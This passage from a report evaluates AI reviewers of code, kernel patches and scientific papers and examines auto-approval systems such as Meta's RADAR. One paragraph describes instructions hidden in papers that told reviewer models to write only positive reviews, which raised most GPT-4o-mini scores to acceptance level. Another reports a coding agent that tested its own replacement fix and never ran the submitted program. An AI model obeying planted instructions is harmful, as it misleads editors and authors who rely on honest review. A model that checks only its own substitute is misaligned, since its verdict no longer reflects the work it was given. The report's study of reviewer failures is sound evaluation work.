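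Along with those two extra false alarms, the team gets explanations that, according to model judges, locate the fault in nearly all the buggy programs, and 9.2 fixes that pass the task's tests. That looks worthwhile if a developer reads the explanations. A pipeline that uses only the verdict gets the extra false alarms and no benefit. On the audited labels, before the second round of corrections, the fullest prompt adds 4.9 false alarms instead of two.

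A proposed fix can also break a working program. Reviewers proposed 121 fixes to 57 programs that were still considered correct after all the checks, and 29% of those fixes failed the tests or didn't run. The sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from 14% to 44%.

An AI reviewer that could run code still rejected correct programs. Farrag gave the HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra. The agent caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%), based on the audited labels. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Those runs could show that the fix worked, but they couldn't show that the original was broken because the agent never ran it.

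Giving the six ordinary reviewers the results of running the examples in each task's description lowered false rejection by 1.5 points on the audited labels and made no clear difference on the corrected ones.

### Kernel patches and pull requests

All these programs are short, and each comes with a description of what it should do. A change to a large codebase may depend on thousands of lines that it doesn't touch, and often nobody has written down everything it must not break.

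Sashiko is a reviewer for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads the patches (proposed changes) that developers send to the kernel's mailing lists, along with the surrounding code, and writes comments. In *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, Gushchin (2026) tested it on 1,000 recent bugs that developers had later fixed. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of them, up from little more than 30% for an early version.

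This result shows that Sashiko can find many bugs that people miss. The project's own page, Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, describes the result as in some sense already above the human level, since people had missed every one of these bugs. That comparison is unfair to people, because the test includes only bugs they missed. Gushchin notes that some of the bugs, such as certain performance problems, are very hard or impossible to see in the code.

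The test contained no sound patches, so it can't give a false rejection rate. Gushchin wrote that Sashiko is "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raises too many minor points. The project page puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of those as debatable. The share of findings that are false also differs from the share of sound patches that draw an objection. For example, if a reviewer makes five comments on every sound patch, four of them valid but trivial and one false, only 20% of its findings are false, but it objects to every sound patch.

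Measuring false rejection would require patches known to be sound. Gushchin asked for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits". Lorenzo Stoakes, a kernel maintainer, answered that the kernel might not have any, and Gushchin agreed that this was why the problem was so hard. Farrag's experience supports this, since even textbook exercises a few lines long contained dozens of unnoticed defects.

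*What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, counted 252 reviews with findings among 406 sets of patches on the kernel's memory-management mailing list. It also relays the maintainer Andrew Morton's estimate that about 60% of Sashiko's reviews hit a real bug. If that rate applies to these 252 reviews, about 101 of them flagged patches without a real bug. At most 154 other sets drew no findings. Even if all of those were sound, Sashiko objected to about 101 of 255 sound sets, or 40%. This rough estimate assumes one review per set and counts any finding as a rejection, however minor. Counting only serious findings would give a lower figure.

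In the same analysis, about 9% of the findings fit neither category because they concerned bugs that were in the code before the patch. Such a finding can be correct even when the patch is sound, so anyone running a test has to decide beforehand whether to count it as a false alarm. It may well feel like one to whoever wrote the patch, who is being asked to deal with somebody else's bug.

Kernel developers disagree about whether Sashiko's reviews are worth the noise. Morton wants to make them mandatory for memory-management patches. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained of "useless noise" and misleading comments, and objected to the bot issuing the formal statement that human reviewers use to endorse a patch. In *False positive identification rate* (2026), a thread on the news site LWN, the reader iabervon pointed out that testing on past bugs checks only one kind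 of error, and that a convincing false alarm could lead a developer to break working code. Another reader, who uses Sashiko, replied that it is seldom wrong when it firmly calls something a bug. Farrag's results suggest that iabervon's worry is reasonable, at least where developers accept a reviewer's fixes without testing them.

There is also a trade-off between false alarms and missed bugs. Gushchin thought that the prompts Sashiko grew out of had been so heavily biased towards avoiding false alarms that they missed real bugs, but he had no firm figures. *Learning From Developers* (2026), which studied ten years of patch review in the kernel's memory subsystem, reports that its rule-based checker had a false positive rate 1.6 times lower. That ratio doesn't show how many sound patches the checker would still flag.

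Independent benchmarks of pull requests can measure both errors if they include changes that need no correction. Mahmud's survey of earlier work lists SWR-Bench, which tests review comments on pull requests, as including such changes. Farrag describes a study by Guo and colleagues in which six models reviewed patches from a coding agent. Five of the six rejected fewer acceptable patches when they had the official test results, and two of them then judged every patch correctly. A team reviewing a new change usually lacks such a complete set of tests, so these results are closer to an upper limit on a reviewer's accuracy than to a forecast of it.

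### Why the results differ from those on lenient judges

Jain and colleagues' judges approved most invalid comments on students' programs, while Mahmud's reviewers rejected nearly every buggy hardware module. Newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both experiments used GPT-4.1. It was lenient with the comments, like the other judges, but harsh with the modules. Newer and stronger code reviewers do seem to reject correct code less often, but that makes them less strict.

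The experiments tested whether prompts explain the difference in leniency. Asking reviewers for an explanation and a fix made them harsher, while reasoning before the verdict made GPT-4.1 more lenient. Jain and colleagues had also asked for analysis before the verdict. This might explain part of the difference but can't explain all of it, because GPT-4.1 still caught 91% of the hardware bugs when it reasoned first. Mahmud's prompt also warned reviewers not to assume that code was correct just because it was valid Verilog, but Jain and colleagues' judges were lenient despite a similar warning.

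A specification gives a reviewer something definite to check the code against, and perhaps also something to misread or embellish. But Jain and colleagues' judges had the assignment, the test results and a corrected program, so a reference doesn't by itself make a model strict. None of these experiments tested the same reviewer on the same code with and without its specification. They also didn't compare judging code with judging a comment about code, which is the most obvious difference between the two tasks. A faulty comment may be harder to reject because it reads like helpful advice, but this is a guess.

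**Length.** Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 99% of the bugs in Mahmud's modules, which were at most 134 lines long, and named the real fault every time. In Sashiko, the same model found 53% of the kernel bugs. The kernel code's greater length and complexity may explain the gap, but the kernel patches also lacked a full specification, and all their bugs had already got past human reviewers. Within Mahmud's test, the longer designs with several interacting parts had the most false rejections, so length may increase false alarms as well as missed bugs. But those designs also came from a different source, and engineers had inserted their bugs by hand, so the effect of length alone remains untested.

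## Experiments on reviewers of scientific papers

The code reviewers in those experiments had to call each program correct or buggy, but a model acting as referee usually writes comments and gives a score. Most experiments measure the share of planted errors that the comments mention, called the *detection rate*. Like most figures from the trials with human referees at medical journals, it measures how often reviewers notice errors and is not a catch rate.

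### Errors planted in thirty preprints

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The errors were in mathematics, numbers or citations, or were more general, such as a method that doesn't match the results, and they had three levels of severity. A subtle numerical error might be a figure whose second decimal differs between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

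Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Eight of them came from testing four general tools with two prompts each: a single sentence asking for a referee report, and 978 lines of detailed instructions. The next table gives their detection rates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could run programs and look up papers.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short → long prompt | Machine learning, short → long prompt |
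|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% → 61.0% | 34.4% → 73.3% |

With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found at least five times as many errors as Gemini. The long prompt narrowed the gap, mainly by helping the weaker models.

Tools were of little use until the prompt included instructions on how to review. With the short prompt, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any scripts, and it found fewer errors than the same model without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 longer scripts and found 91% of the numerical errors in astrophysics, compared with 79% for the model without tools. It never fetched a cited paper, although it could have.

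Skepthical, a reviewer the researchers built, always fetches cited papers. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models had already learned that literature. Overall, Skepthical found 71% of the astrophysics errors and 77% of the machine-learning ones. GPT-5.5 came within two percentage points of it in both fields with a more concise version of the long prompt.

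Almost every system found a larger share of the more severe errors. The strongest three still found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two small open-weight models tuned for reviewing papers found less than 5% of even the blatant ones.

For every system except the two small models, less than 9% of the complaints about clean copies of the astrophysics papers were clearly false. For the three single models with the long prompt, between 11.5% and 22.7% of the complaints about machine-learning papers were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the larger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

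Like the figure for Sashiko, the kernel reviewer, these are shares of complaints, not false rejection rates. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 clean astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. Real preprints evidently contain many genuine faults even without planted ones. If every valid complaint led to a rejection, hardly any of the clean copies would pass. An editor would need to know which complaints were serious enough to reject a paper, but the reviewers weren't asked to judge that.

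### Long lists and missing information

A longer list of comments is more likely to include a planted error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, while Reviewer3 made 125, so part of GPT-5.5's lead may come from commenting more. Litvak did not check whether the comments that didn't identify planted errors were right.

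*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that two systems limited to five to ten high-priority comments per paper detected fewer planted errors, and suggests that counting detected errors may undervalue these systems. Someone deciding whether to accept a paper may well prefer a few serious objections to 51 comments of unknown quality.

Pooling all the systems' comments raised Litvak's total to 93 errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the paper's statements about preregistration and having reported all its measures, and no system's comments mentioned their absence. Noticing a gap like this requires knowing what a paper should contain, because nothing in the remaining text is wrong.

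### Conclusions that don't follow

Models also have trouble detecting faults in a paper's reasoning. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used a model to edit 133 accepted papers so that their results no longer supported their claims. For example, an edit might present a correlation as causal, or lower a score in a table but leave the praise for it in the text. They compared the 391 faulty versions with 540 versions with only harmless changes, such as British spellings or sentences switched between active and passive voice.

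The researchers measured how many comments concerned the paper's soundness, what share of the review was positive, and what score the reviewer gave. The faulty reasoning affected these measures no more than the harmless edits did, to within statistical error, for every reviewer tested, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two models trained on peer reviews. The measures were sensitive enough to detect a response, since all three changed significantly when the researchers simulated a reviewer that added one comment about the fault and lowered its score.

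An average can still hide some detections, especially since the reviews varied a lot even after harmless edits. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) took 115 papers from the same collection and counted how often reviews identified the planted fault. Existing systems identified it in 2% to 21% of papers, and the paper's own system, also called ProReviewer, did so in 27%.

ProReviewer keeps a log of the paper's claims and marks each as supported, weak or invalid while it reads. Comparing the log with the final review shows which problems it recorded but left out. The researchers examined 50 cases in which the review did not mention an unsupported conclusion. In 44% of them, the log had recorded the problem, but the review listed other weaknesses instead. If that sample is typical, ProReviewer identified about 59% of the faulty conclusions but reported only 27%.

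### Inflated and deflated scores

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested whether models give better papers higher scores. The study used 165 submissions to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), most of them chosen in equal numbers from clear accepts, borderline papers and clear rejects. The reviewers were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Both are older open-weight models, not frontier models, so the results are weak evidence of how well the best current reviewers perform.

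Human referees gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear accepts 6.8. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. When the models were given only the text, their averages for the groups were within 0.2 points of each other, so lowering all the scores would not have helped an editor tell good papers from bad.

Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers, leaving evidence in the paper that contradicted each error. The models detected 12.1% of them. Instructing the models to cross-check numbers, figures and claims raised this to 22.2%. Showing them the figures as well as the text lowered detection and raised the scores. When the models had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not seen.

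Qwen then acted as editor, reading each paper with its pair of reviews and deciding whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least six. Since even the clear rejects averaged 7.0 or more, that rule must have accepted nearly everything. The 60.6% is therefore probably close to the share of these papers that the conference had accepted, which is the match rate an editor would get by accepting every paper.

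Not all models inflate scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human referees on 898 papers from three conferences. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, on scales that run to 10. The Gemini and Qwen models also gave higher scores than people did. But GPT-5.4 scored papers about half a point lower than people did at two of the conferences, and GPT-5.4-mini scored below the human average at all three.

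If the pass mark were 8, the score that the researchers treat as acceptance-level, Llama would block 2.7% of the ICLR 2025 papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash 14.3%, Claude Haiku 4.5 80.5% and GPT-5.4-mini 100%. The conference had rejected about a quarter of the sampled papers. Even if every paper Llama blocked were one of these, its catch rate would be only about 11%. GPT-5.4-mini's catch rate and false rejection rate would both be 100%, so its discrimination at this pass mark would be zero.

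Setting a different pass mark for each model would fix this if the model ranks papers well, and there is some evidence that newer models do. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave significantly higher scores to 200 accepted ICLR papers than to 100 rejected ones. Google's Gemini gave the rejected papers a median score of 6, compared with 4 from the other two models and from people. It also gave 16 of them an 8, a score the other two models never gave to a rejected paper.

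A reviewer can misjudge many individual papers even when the difference between the two groups is significant. The comparison also treats the conference's decision as correct, although conferences reject sound papers for reasons such as lack of novelty. The text of a review may also be less informative than its score. *PRISM* (2026) rated reviews on several qualities and found that human reviews differed between accepted and rejected papers, while reviews from five automated systems were almost the same for both.

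### Naming a fault and accepting the paper

Few of these experiments measured decisions to accept or reject a paper. Zubeldia and colleagues, Litvak, and Fang and colleagues counted how many planted errors reviewers named, while Dycke and Gurevych compared comments and scores. In Alharbi's study, a model acting as editor accepted or rejected papers, but the study checked its decisions against the conference's rather than against the planted errors.

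Counting detected errors overstates how often a reviewer blocks flawed papers, because the reviewer gets full credit for mentioning an error even if it treats the error as trivial. If each paper has one planted error, the detection rate is therefore an upper limit on the rate of rejections for the right reason. Rejections for other reasons would presumably also affect the copies without planted errors, so they wouldn't show that the reviewer can distinguish flawed papers from sound ones.

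In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 recent papers so that the numbers contradicted the rest of the paper, then had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 review both versions. More than nine in ten reviews of the altered papers quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For Haiku and Sonnet, the drop was smaller than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. A drop of that size would make a paper fail only if it was already close to the pass mark.

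The nine-in-ten figure probably overstates how many reviewers noticed a problem, because it includes reviews that quoted a wrong number in their summary, where a model might have repeated it without objecting. Five incorrect numbers might justify requesting corrections rather than rejecting the paper, particularly if the tables still show the right values.

When the researchers removed the experiments section and every table, Opus lowered its score by about 6 points, Sonnet by about 2.5 and Haiku not at all. This result is harder to excuse, because a paper with no evidence left in it would have got almost the same score as the original.

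Instructions hidden in a paper can also raise the score without reducing the criticism. Li and colleagues hid an instruction in each paper to write only a positive review. Among ICLR 2023 papers that GPT-4o-mini had scored below 8, 92% then received at least an 8, which is an acceptance-level score. But only 21% of the reviews contained fewer negative remarks than before, so at least 70% of the papers reached that score with no reduction in criticism. GPT-5.4 was much harder to manipulate and raised only 5% of its low-scoring papers to 8 or more.

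### Fabricated papers

The contradiction is clearest when the criticism is about fabrication. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a model write papers about experiments that had never taken place. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers decided whether each one was accepted by comparing its average score with two pass marks based on real ICLR submissions.

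Depending on the type of fabrication, the panel accepted 32% to 67% of the papers at the stricter pass mark and 49% to 82% at the looser one. All the papers were defective, so the panel caught 33% to 68% of them at the stricter mark and 18% to 51% at the looser one. The researchers had chosen the stricter mark so that the panel would accept real submissions about as often as the conference did (32%). At that mark, the panel would reject about 68% of real submissions. Subtracting this from the catch rates gives a discrimination between fabricated and real papers of between about zero and −35 points, so the panel would be no more likely to reject a fabricated paper than a real one.

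At least one reviewer raised integrity concerns in 31% to 52% of the fabricated papers. Most of these warnings came from o3, which still gave accepting scores to 26% to 52% of the papers it had warned about. The other two models often did the same, but they raised so few concerns that their percentages are based on only a few papers.

Asking the reviewers to check for fabrication led them to raise more concerns but did not make them stricter. In a test with 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, the share that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%. The share accepted at the stricter pass mark also rose, from 28% to 44%. These acceptance rates appear to cover all 100 papers, so some of the additional papers accepted may have been real.

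The reviewers also had to label each paper as either supported or at risk of being fabricated. o3's labels did much better than the panel's scores. It flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones, a discrimination of 37 points. The other two models flagged none of the fabricated papers. Jiang and colleagues recommend that conferences reject a flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. With o3's labels, this rule would stop most of the fabricated papers, but senior reviewers would also have to look at nearly half of the real ones.

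These models are now old, and newer ones may flag fabrications more accurately. But better detection alone would not solve the problem, because the decision depended on the score, and the reviewers' concerns had little influence on it.

### Acting on the finding instead of the score

A separate check can catch some errors without relying on the reviewer's score. Nguyen and Bagci built a program that recalculates each number in a paper from the raw data. They tested it on 24 papers, most with six planted errors. An AI agent revised each paper in response to a model's review. With the review alone, an average of 3.1 errors per paper remained. When the program also flagged wrong numbers to the agent after every edit, none remained.

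Blocking each faulty edit worked as well as the messages but took the agent more than twice as many steps. Refusing random edits at about the same rate left 2.7 errors per paper, so the agent needed to know what was wrong, not just that something was. Offering the program as an optional tool left 3.0 errors per paper.

This kind of check works only where the raw data are available and the correct answer can be calculated. It can't judge whether a conclusion follows from the results. In a new review of the finished papers, a model gave the same average score, 27.0 out of 100, to papers that still contained about three errors each and to papers whose errors had all been removed because of the messages.

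## Records from reviewers in everyday use

Researchers running an experiment know which items are defective, but a company that runs a reviewer on its daily work usually doesn't. It therefore reports what it can count, such as approvals, comments and changes that someone later had to undo. Meta has published one of the larger such records, for RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that can approve a diff and merge it (Meta says "land") without anyone reading it.

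Meta built RADAR because its developers were producing more code than their colleagues could review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that developers were submitting 51% more diffs per month than a year earlier and that the diffs people landed contained about twice as much code. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

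### How a diff gets through RADAR

RADAR first checks whether a diff is eligible. If a person wrote it, that person must have a suitable role and belong to an on-call rotation. The diff can't touch open-source code or code covered by financial-reporting rules, and nobody can have already rejected it. Different rules apply to code written by programs. Meta's coding agent RACER works from prepared prompts called runbooks. A runbook qualifies only if, over the past 60 days, its diffs caused no production incidents (failures in the live service) and people rarely reverted or rejected them.

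Next, a machine-learning model gives each diff a risk score based on how likely it is to cause an incident, and only diffs below a cut-off continue. By default, a person's diff has to be among the safest 5%. The limit is the safest 20% for most AI tools and the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record. Each part of the company can choose its own limits, and one has in effect stopped using the score for diffs written by bots.

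A language model then reads the code. It sorts the changes into safe kinds, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, and risky kinds, such as logic errors or security holes. It approves the diff only if every change is of a safe kind and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. RADAR also runs deterministic validation checks before it lands anything. Approved diffs from bots then wait for a set time, during which a person can still reject them. A person whose diff passes these checks can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. Diffs that meet stricter criteria can skip that later review too.

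A diff that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. Diffs from some codemods, which are programs that make the same edit in many places, never reach the language model. If a codemod doesn't itself use a language model, Meta can vet it once and then accept all its diffs.

### What RADAR's totals leave out

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%, when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. It had recently approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, which means it turned away about 397 of every 1,000. The system as a whole therefore does block diffs, but the language model inside it may block very few. The risk score might stop 390 of those 397 and the language model seven, or the other way round. Adams and colleagues don't break the refusals down by stage, so the language model's own block rate is unknown.

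RADAR can also refuse a diff without finding a fault in it, for example because the diff scored slightly above the risk limit. The person who receives the diff may then approve it unchanged. The 40% that RADAR turns away is therefore a referral rate and can't be compared with the block rate of a reviewer whose rejection stops the work.

The revert rate for diffs that RADAR reviewed was a third of the rate for other diffs, and the rate of production incidents was a fiftieth. Both differences are far too large to be chance, but RADAR is designed to pick changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, and that alone can produce a large gap.

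Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score can flag the riskiest 10% of diffs and include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% of diffs contain the remaining 40%, so their incident rate is 0.44 times the average, while the flagged diffs' rate is six times the average. The unflagged diffs therefore have less than a thirteenth of the flagged diffs' incident rate before any review. RADAR also excludes sensitive code and favours harmless kinds of change, which should widen the gap. A language model that approved every diff it read could therefore have a similar record.

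The choice of denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is. The paper gives reverts and incidents "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", but RADAR landed only 62% of those. If the rest never landed, nobody could have reverted them. Counting only landed diffs for both groups would then raise RADAR's revert rate from 33% to 54% of the rate for other diffs, and put its incident rate at about one thirty-first of theirs. If people landed the rest, RADAR's record includes changes that a person approved.

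Adams and colleagues report in a footnote that domain experts examined every incident that RADAR let through and concluded that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. If the experts are right, Meta lost no protection against those incidents by skipping human review. But they made this judgement in hindsight, and it doesn't cover reverts. It also concerns what people would have missed, so it is no evidence that the language model catches anything.

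Meta also relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that this raised the approval rate without making the system less safe. They don't give the earlier approval rate or separate revert and incident rates for before and after the change. They acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time and that diffs were not randomly assigned to RADAR. Random assignment would have separated the effect of review from the effect of selection.

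### GreenLight and trusted authors

PyTorch, an open-source machine learning library, has adopted a version of RADAR that considers both the author and the change when selecting what to approve automatically. PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in May, in guidelines for working with coding agents. The plan limits automatic approval to changes by maintainers who already have the right to approve changes to the files in question. The stated aim is to speed up pull requests that are already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging. By November the system was in use under the name GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

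The only evidence of quality in the guidelines is a remark that RADAR's approvals have been good inside Meta. Even a detailed record from GreenLight would be hard to interpret. The people who submit changes to GreenLight are experts on the code they are changing, so few of their low-risk changes are likely to be defective. The record would probably show a high approval rate and hardly any reverts whether or not the AI reviewer worked well.

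PyTorch also plans a separate AI tool that answers a fixed list of questions about each change, such as whether it adds a new public function. PyTorch doesn't call this code review, because it isn't meant to replace a human reviewer. The tool would be easier to evaluate than GreenLight, since anyone can look at the change and see whether each answer is right.

### Reverts as a guardrail

On Anthropic's Claude Code team, open findings from AI reviewers block a merge. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks reverts and incidents to check that this doesn't cause harm. The team reasons that if they rise, the time it saved on reviews is going into repairs.

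Wang reports that between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more pull requests than before.

The AI reviewers are one part of a long series of checks. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, it must pass tests, a search for bugs and a separate security review. A classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The tests run again just before the merge. Anthropic's staff then use the new version before it is gradually released to customers.

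Any of these steps could have lowered the share of reverts, and so could better code from Claude or a larger proportion of small, routine changes. Instead of reverting a defective change, the team can also fix the defect in a new pull request or switch off the feature that contains it. A team that gets better at this will revert less even if its reviewers miss just as many defects. Reverts take time to appear, so a comparison should give the newest changes as long to fail as the older ones had.

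A sharp rise in incidents or reverts would be a good reason to bring people back into the process, but these counts are less useful for measuring the reviewer, particularly when failures are rare. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that Customer.io had no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests. The rule of three puts the incident rate for such changes below about 0.6%. But if one change in 1,000 causes an incident, a team that merged 500 changes without any review would still have a 61% chance of seeing none.

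### Low-risk changes at Vercel and Intercom

The web-hosting company Vercel at least compared pull requests of similar risk. According to its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, it merged 671 pull requests without human review after a classifier had rated them low-risk, and reverted none of them. It reverted two of 513 other low-risk pull requests that people did review.

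Vercel correctly concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference, but the comparison couldn't have detected a small one. If the two groups were equally likely to fail, there would be a 19% chance that both reverts fell in the reviewed group. With so few failures, human review of these changes can't have prevented many reverts, but it might have prevented one or two.

One change caused an incident and a rollback during the experiment. The classifier had correctly rated it high-risk and sent it to a person, who approved it, so Vercel's figures on unreviewed changes don't include it. If the high-risk rating counts as a rejection, the classifier rejected the change but could not stop the merge.

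Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* cites figures from the software company Intercom, which approves more than 19% of its pull requests automatically. Intercom reverted 0.53% of the code written by AI and 5.39% of the code written by people. These rates compare code by who wrote it, not who approved it, so they could fit either a strict or a lenient reviewer. The rate for AI may be lower because it was given easier tasks.

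### Counting comments

A reviewer that only comments leaves no approvals to count, so companies report comments instead. If each pull request with substantive comments counted as a rejection, Anthropic's block rate would have risen from 16% to 54% when it adopted Code Review. As with any block rate, the rise could come from defects that people used to miss, objections to sound code, or both. Engineers rarely marked findings as incorrect, which is some evidence for the first explanation.

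Anthropic also reports that pull requests of more than 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 findings, and those of fewer than 50 lines averaged 0.5. The large ones therefore had fewer than 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines, while the small ones had more than 10. Large changes may contain more repetitive code with little to criticise, but the reviewer may also miss more when it has more to read, and a count of findings can't distinguish between these explanations.

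Comment counts can include messages that aren't criticism. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, studied 7,416 comments that 29 bots left on 4,532 pull requests written by AI agents. They classified the comments with GPT-5.1, after checking its labels against people's on a sample of 200. They found that 14% of the comments were about fixing bugs. More than half fitted none of the study's topics. These were mainly about configuration, and many were status notices or other automatic output.

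On pull requests where bots commented more, the average comment tended to be less relevant to the code (a correlation of −0.2). Those pull requests also tended to take longer to merge (a correlation of 0.19), though this may be because large changes attract more comments and take longer anyway.

The quality of the comments had little to do with whether a pull request was merged. The clearest link was very weak, with pull requests that had more relevant comments being slightly less likely to be merged (−0.09). This may be because relevant comments tend to point out real faults, or because difficult changes both attract relevant comments and fail for other reasons.

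### Verdicts and merges on GitHub

In the public record, AI reviewers have almost never formally approved a pull request or requested changes. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from AI agents, each with at least one review comment, and sorted them by the most decisive review each had received. 79% had only "Comment" reviews, 16% had a request for changes and 4% had an approval. Bots were the only reviewers of 281 pull requests, and they left only "Comment" reviews on all of them.

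The bots' formal block rate and approval rate were therefore both zero. These rates probably reflect the bots' settings more than their judgement. Copilot, for example, could not give an approval that counted until GitHub added the option in September 2026, after these data were collected. A study of newer pull requests might find many approvals from Copilot and still no requests for changes.

Human reviewers rarely block changes formally either. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories. One in 23 had received a request for changes, and 62% of the approvals came without a comment. Reviewsaur sells a tool meant to make reviewers read more carefully, and its sample leaves out pull requests that reviewers permanently rejected. Still, an AI reviewer's low block rate may be no lower than that of the people it replaces. These uncommented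 approvals also explain why approvals are so rare in Chowdhury and Ferdous's sample, which includes only pull requests with comments.

Pull requests reviewed only by bots fared worse than those reviewed only by people. Within the "Comment" group, the outcomes were as follows:

| Reviewers | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 281 | 45% | 35% | 20% |
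| People only | 1,176 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that noisy comments from the bots contribute to abandonment, so the lower merge rate may not mean that the bots block bad code. In 60% of the 98 closed pull requests, fewer than a third of the bots' comments concerned a serious problem. But they didn't measure the comments on the 127 merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy.

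A simpler explanation is that nobody was interested in many of these pull requests. A maintainer who wants a change will often comment on it, which moves it out of the bots-only group. Lack of interest would then explain both why only bots reviewed these pull requests and why nobody merged them. The sample of bots is also mixed. GitHub's security scanner had commented on 36 of the 98 closed pull requests, more than Copilot (24) or any other bot.

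The merge rate also depends heavily on which pull requests a study includes. Fatima and colleagues drew their sample from the same collection but didn't exclude pull requests that people had also reviewed. In that sample, 67% of the pull requests with bot comments were merged.

Records of what authors do with the comments would be more informative. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an earlier study in which authors addressed 60% of comments from people but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from bots, depending on the bot. Some of the ignored comments were presumably wrong or trivial, but others may have been correct warnings that nobody read. A low rate therefore shows that a reviewer has little influence, but not necessarily that it has poor judgement.

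### AI products reviewing their own code

AI products on GitHub often review their own code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. AI products reviewed at least 248,641 of them (8.8%). The product that wrote the code reviewed 208,145, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with some reviewed by both. Most of the self-reviewed pull requests were Copilot's. Copilot did nearly all the AI reviews of its own pull requests, whereas other products did almost all the AI reviews of Claude Code's.

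If products went easy on their own code, they might be expected to comment on it less. Three of the four products with enough data commented on it more:

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request by other products | Comments per pull request by the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

This is weak evidence against favouritism. A small number of pull requests with very many comments account for most of the difference, and the typical pull request got similar treatment in both groups. The two groups also differ in size, programming language and type of project. In addition, Copilot can run on models from several companies, so two reviews by the same product may come from different models, and two products may use the same model.

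Differences in the code may also explain why one reviewer seems to treat authors differently. CodeRabbit labelled 35% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions to restructure working code, compared with 10.5% on Copilot's. Claude Code may write code that needs more restructuring, or people may give it larger tasks. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no independent record of which pull requests were defective, so they could not measure a catch rate for any pairing of reviewer and author.

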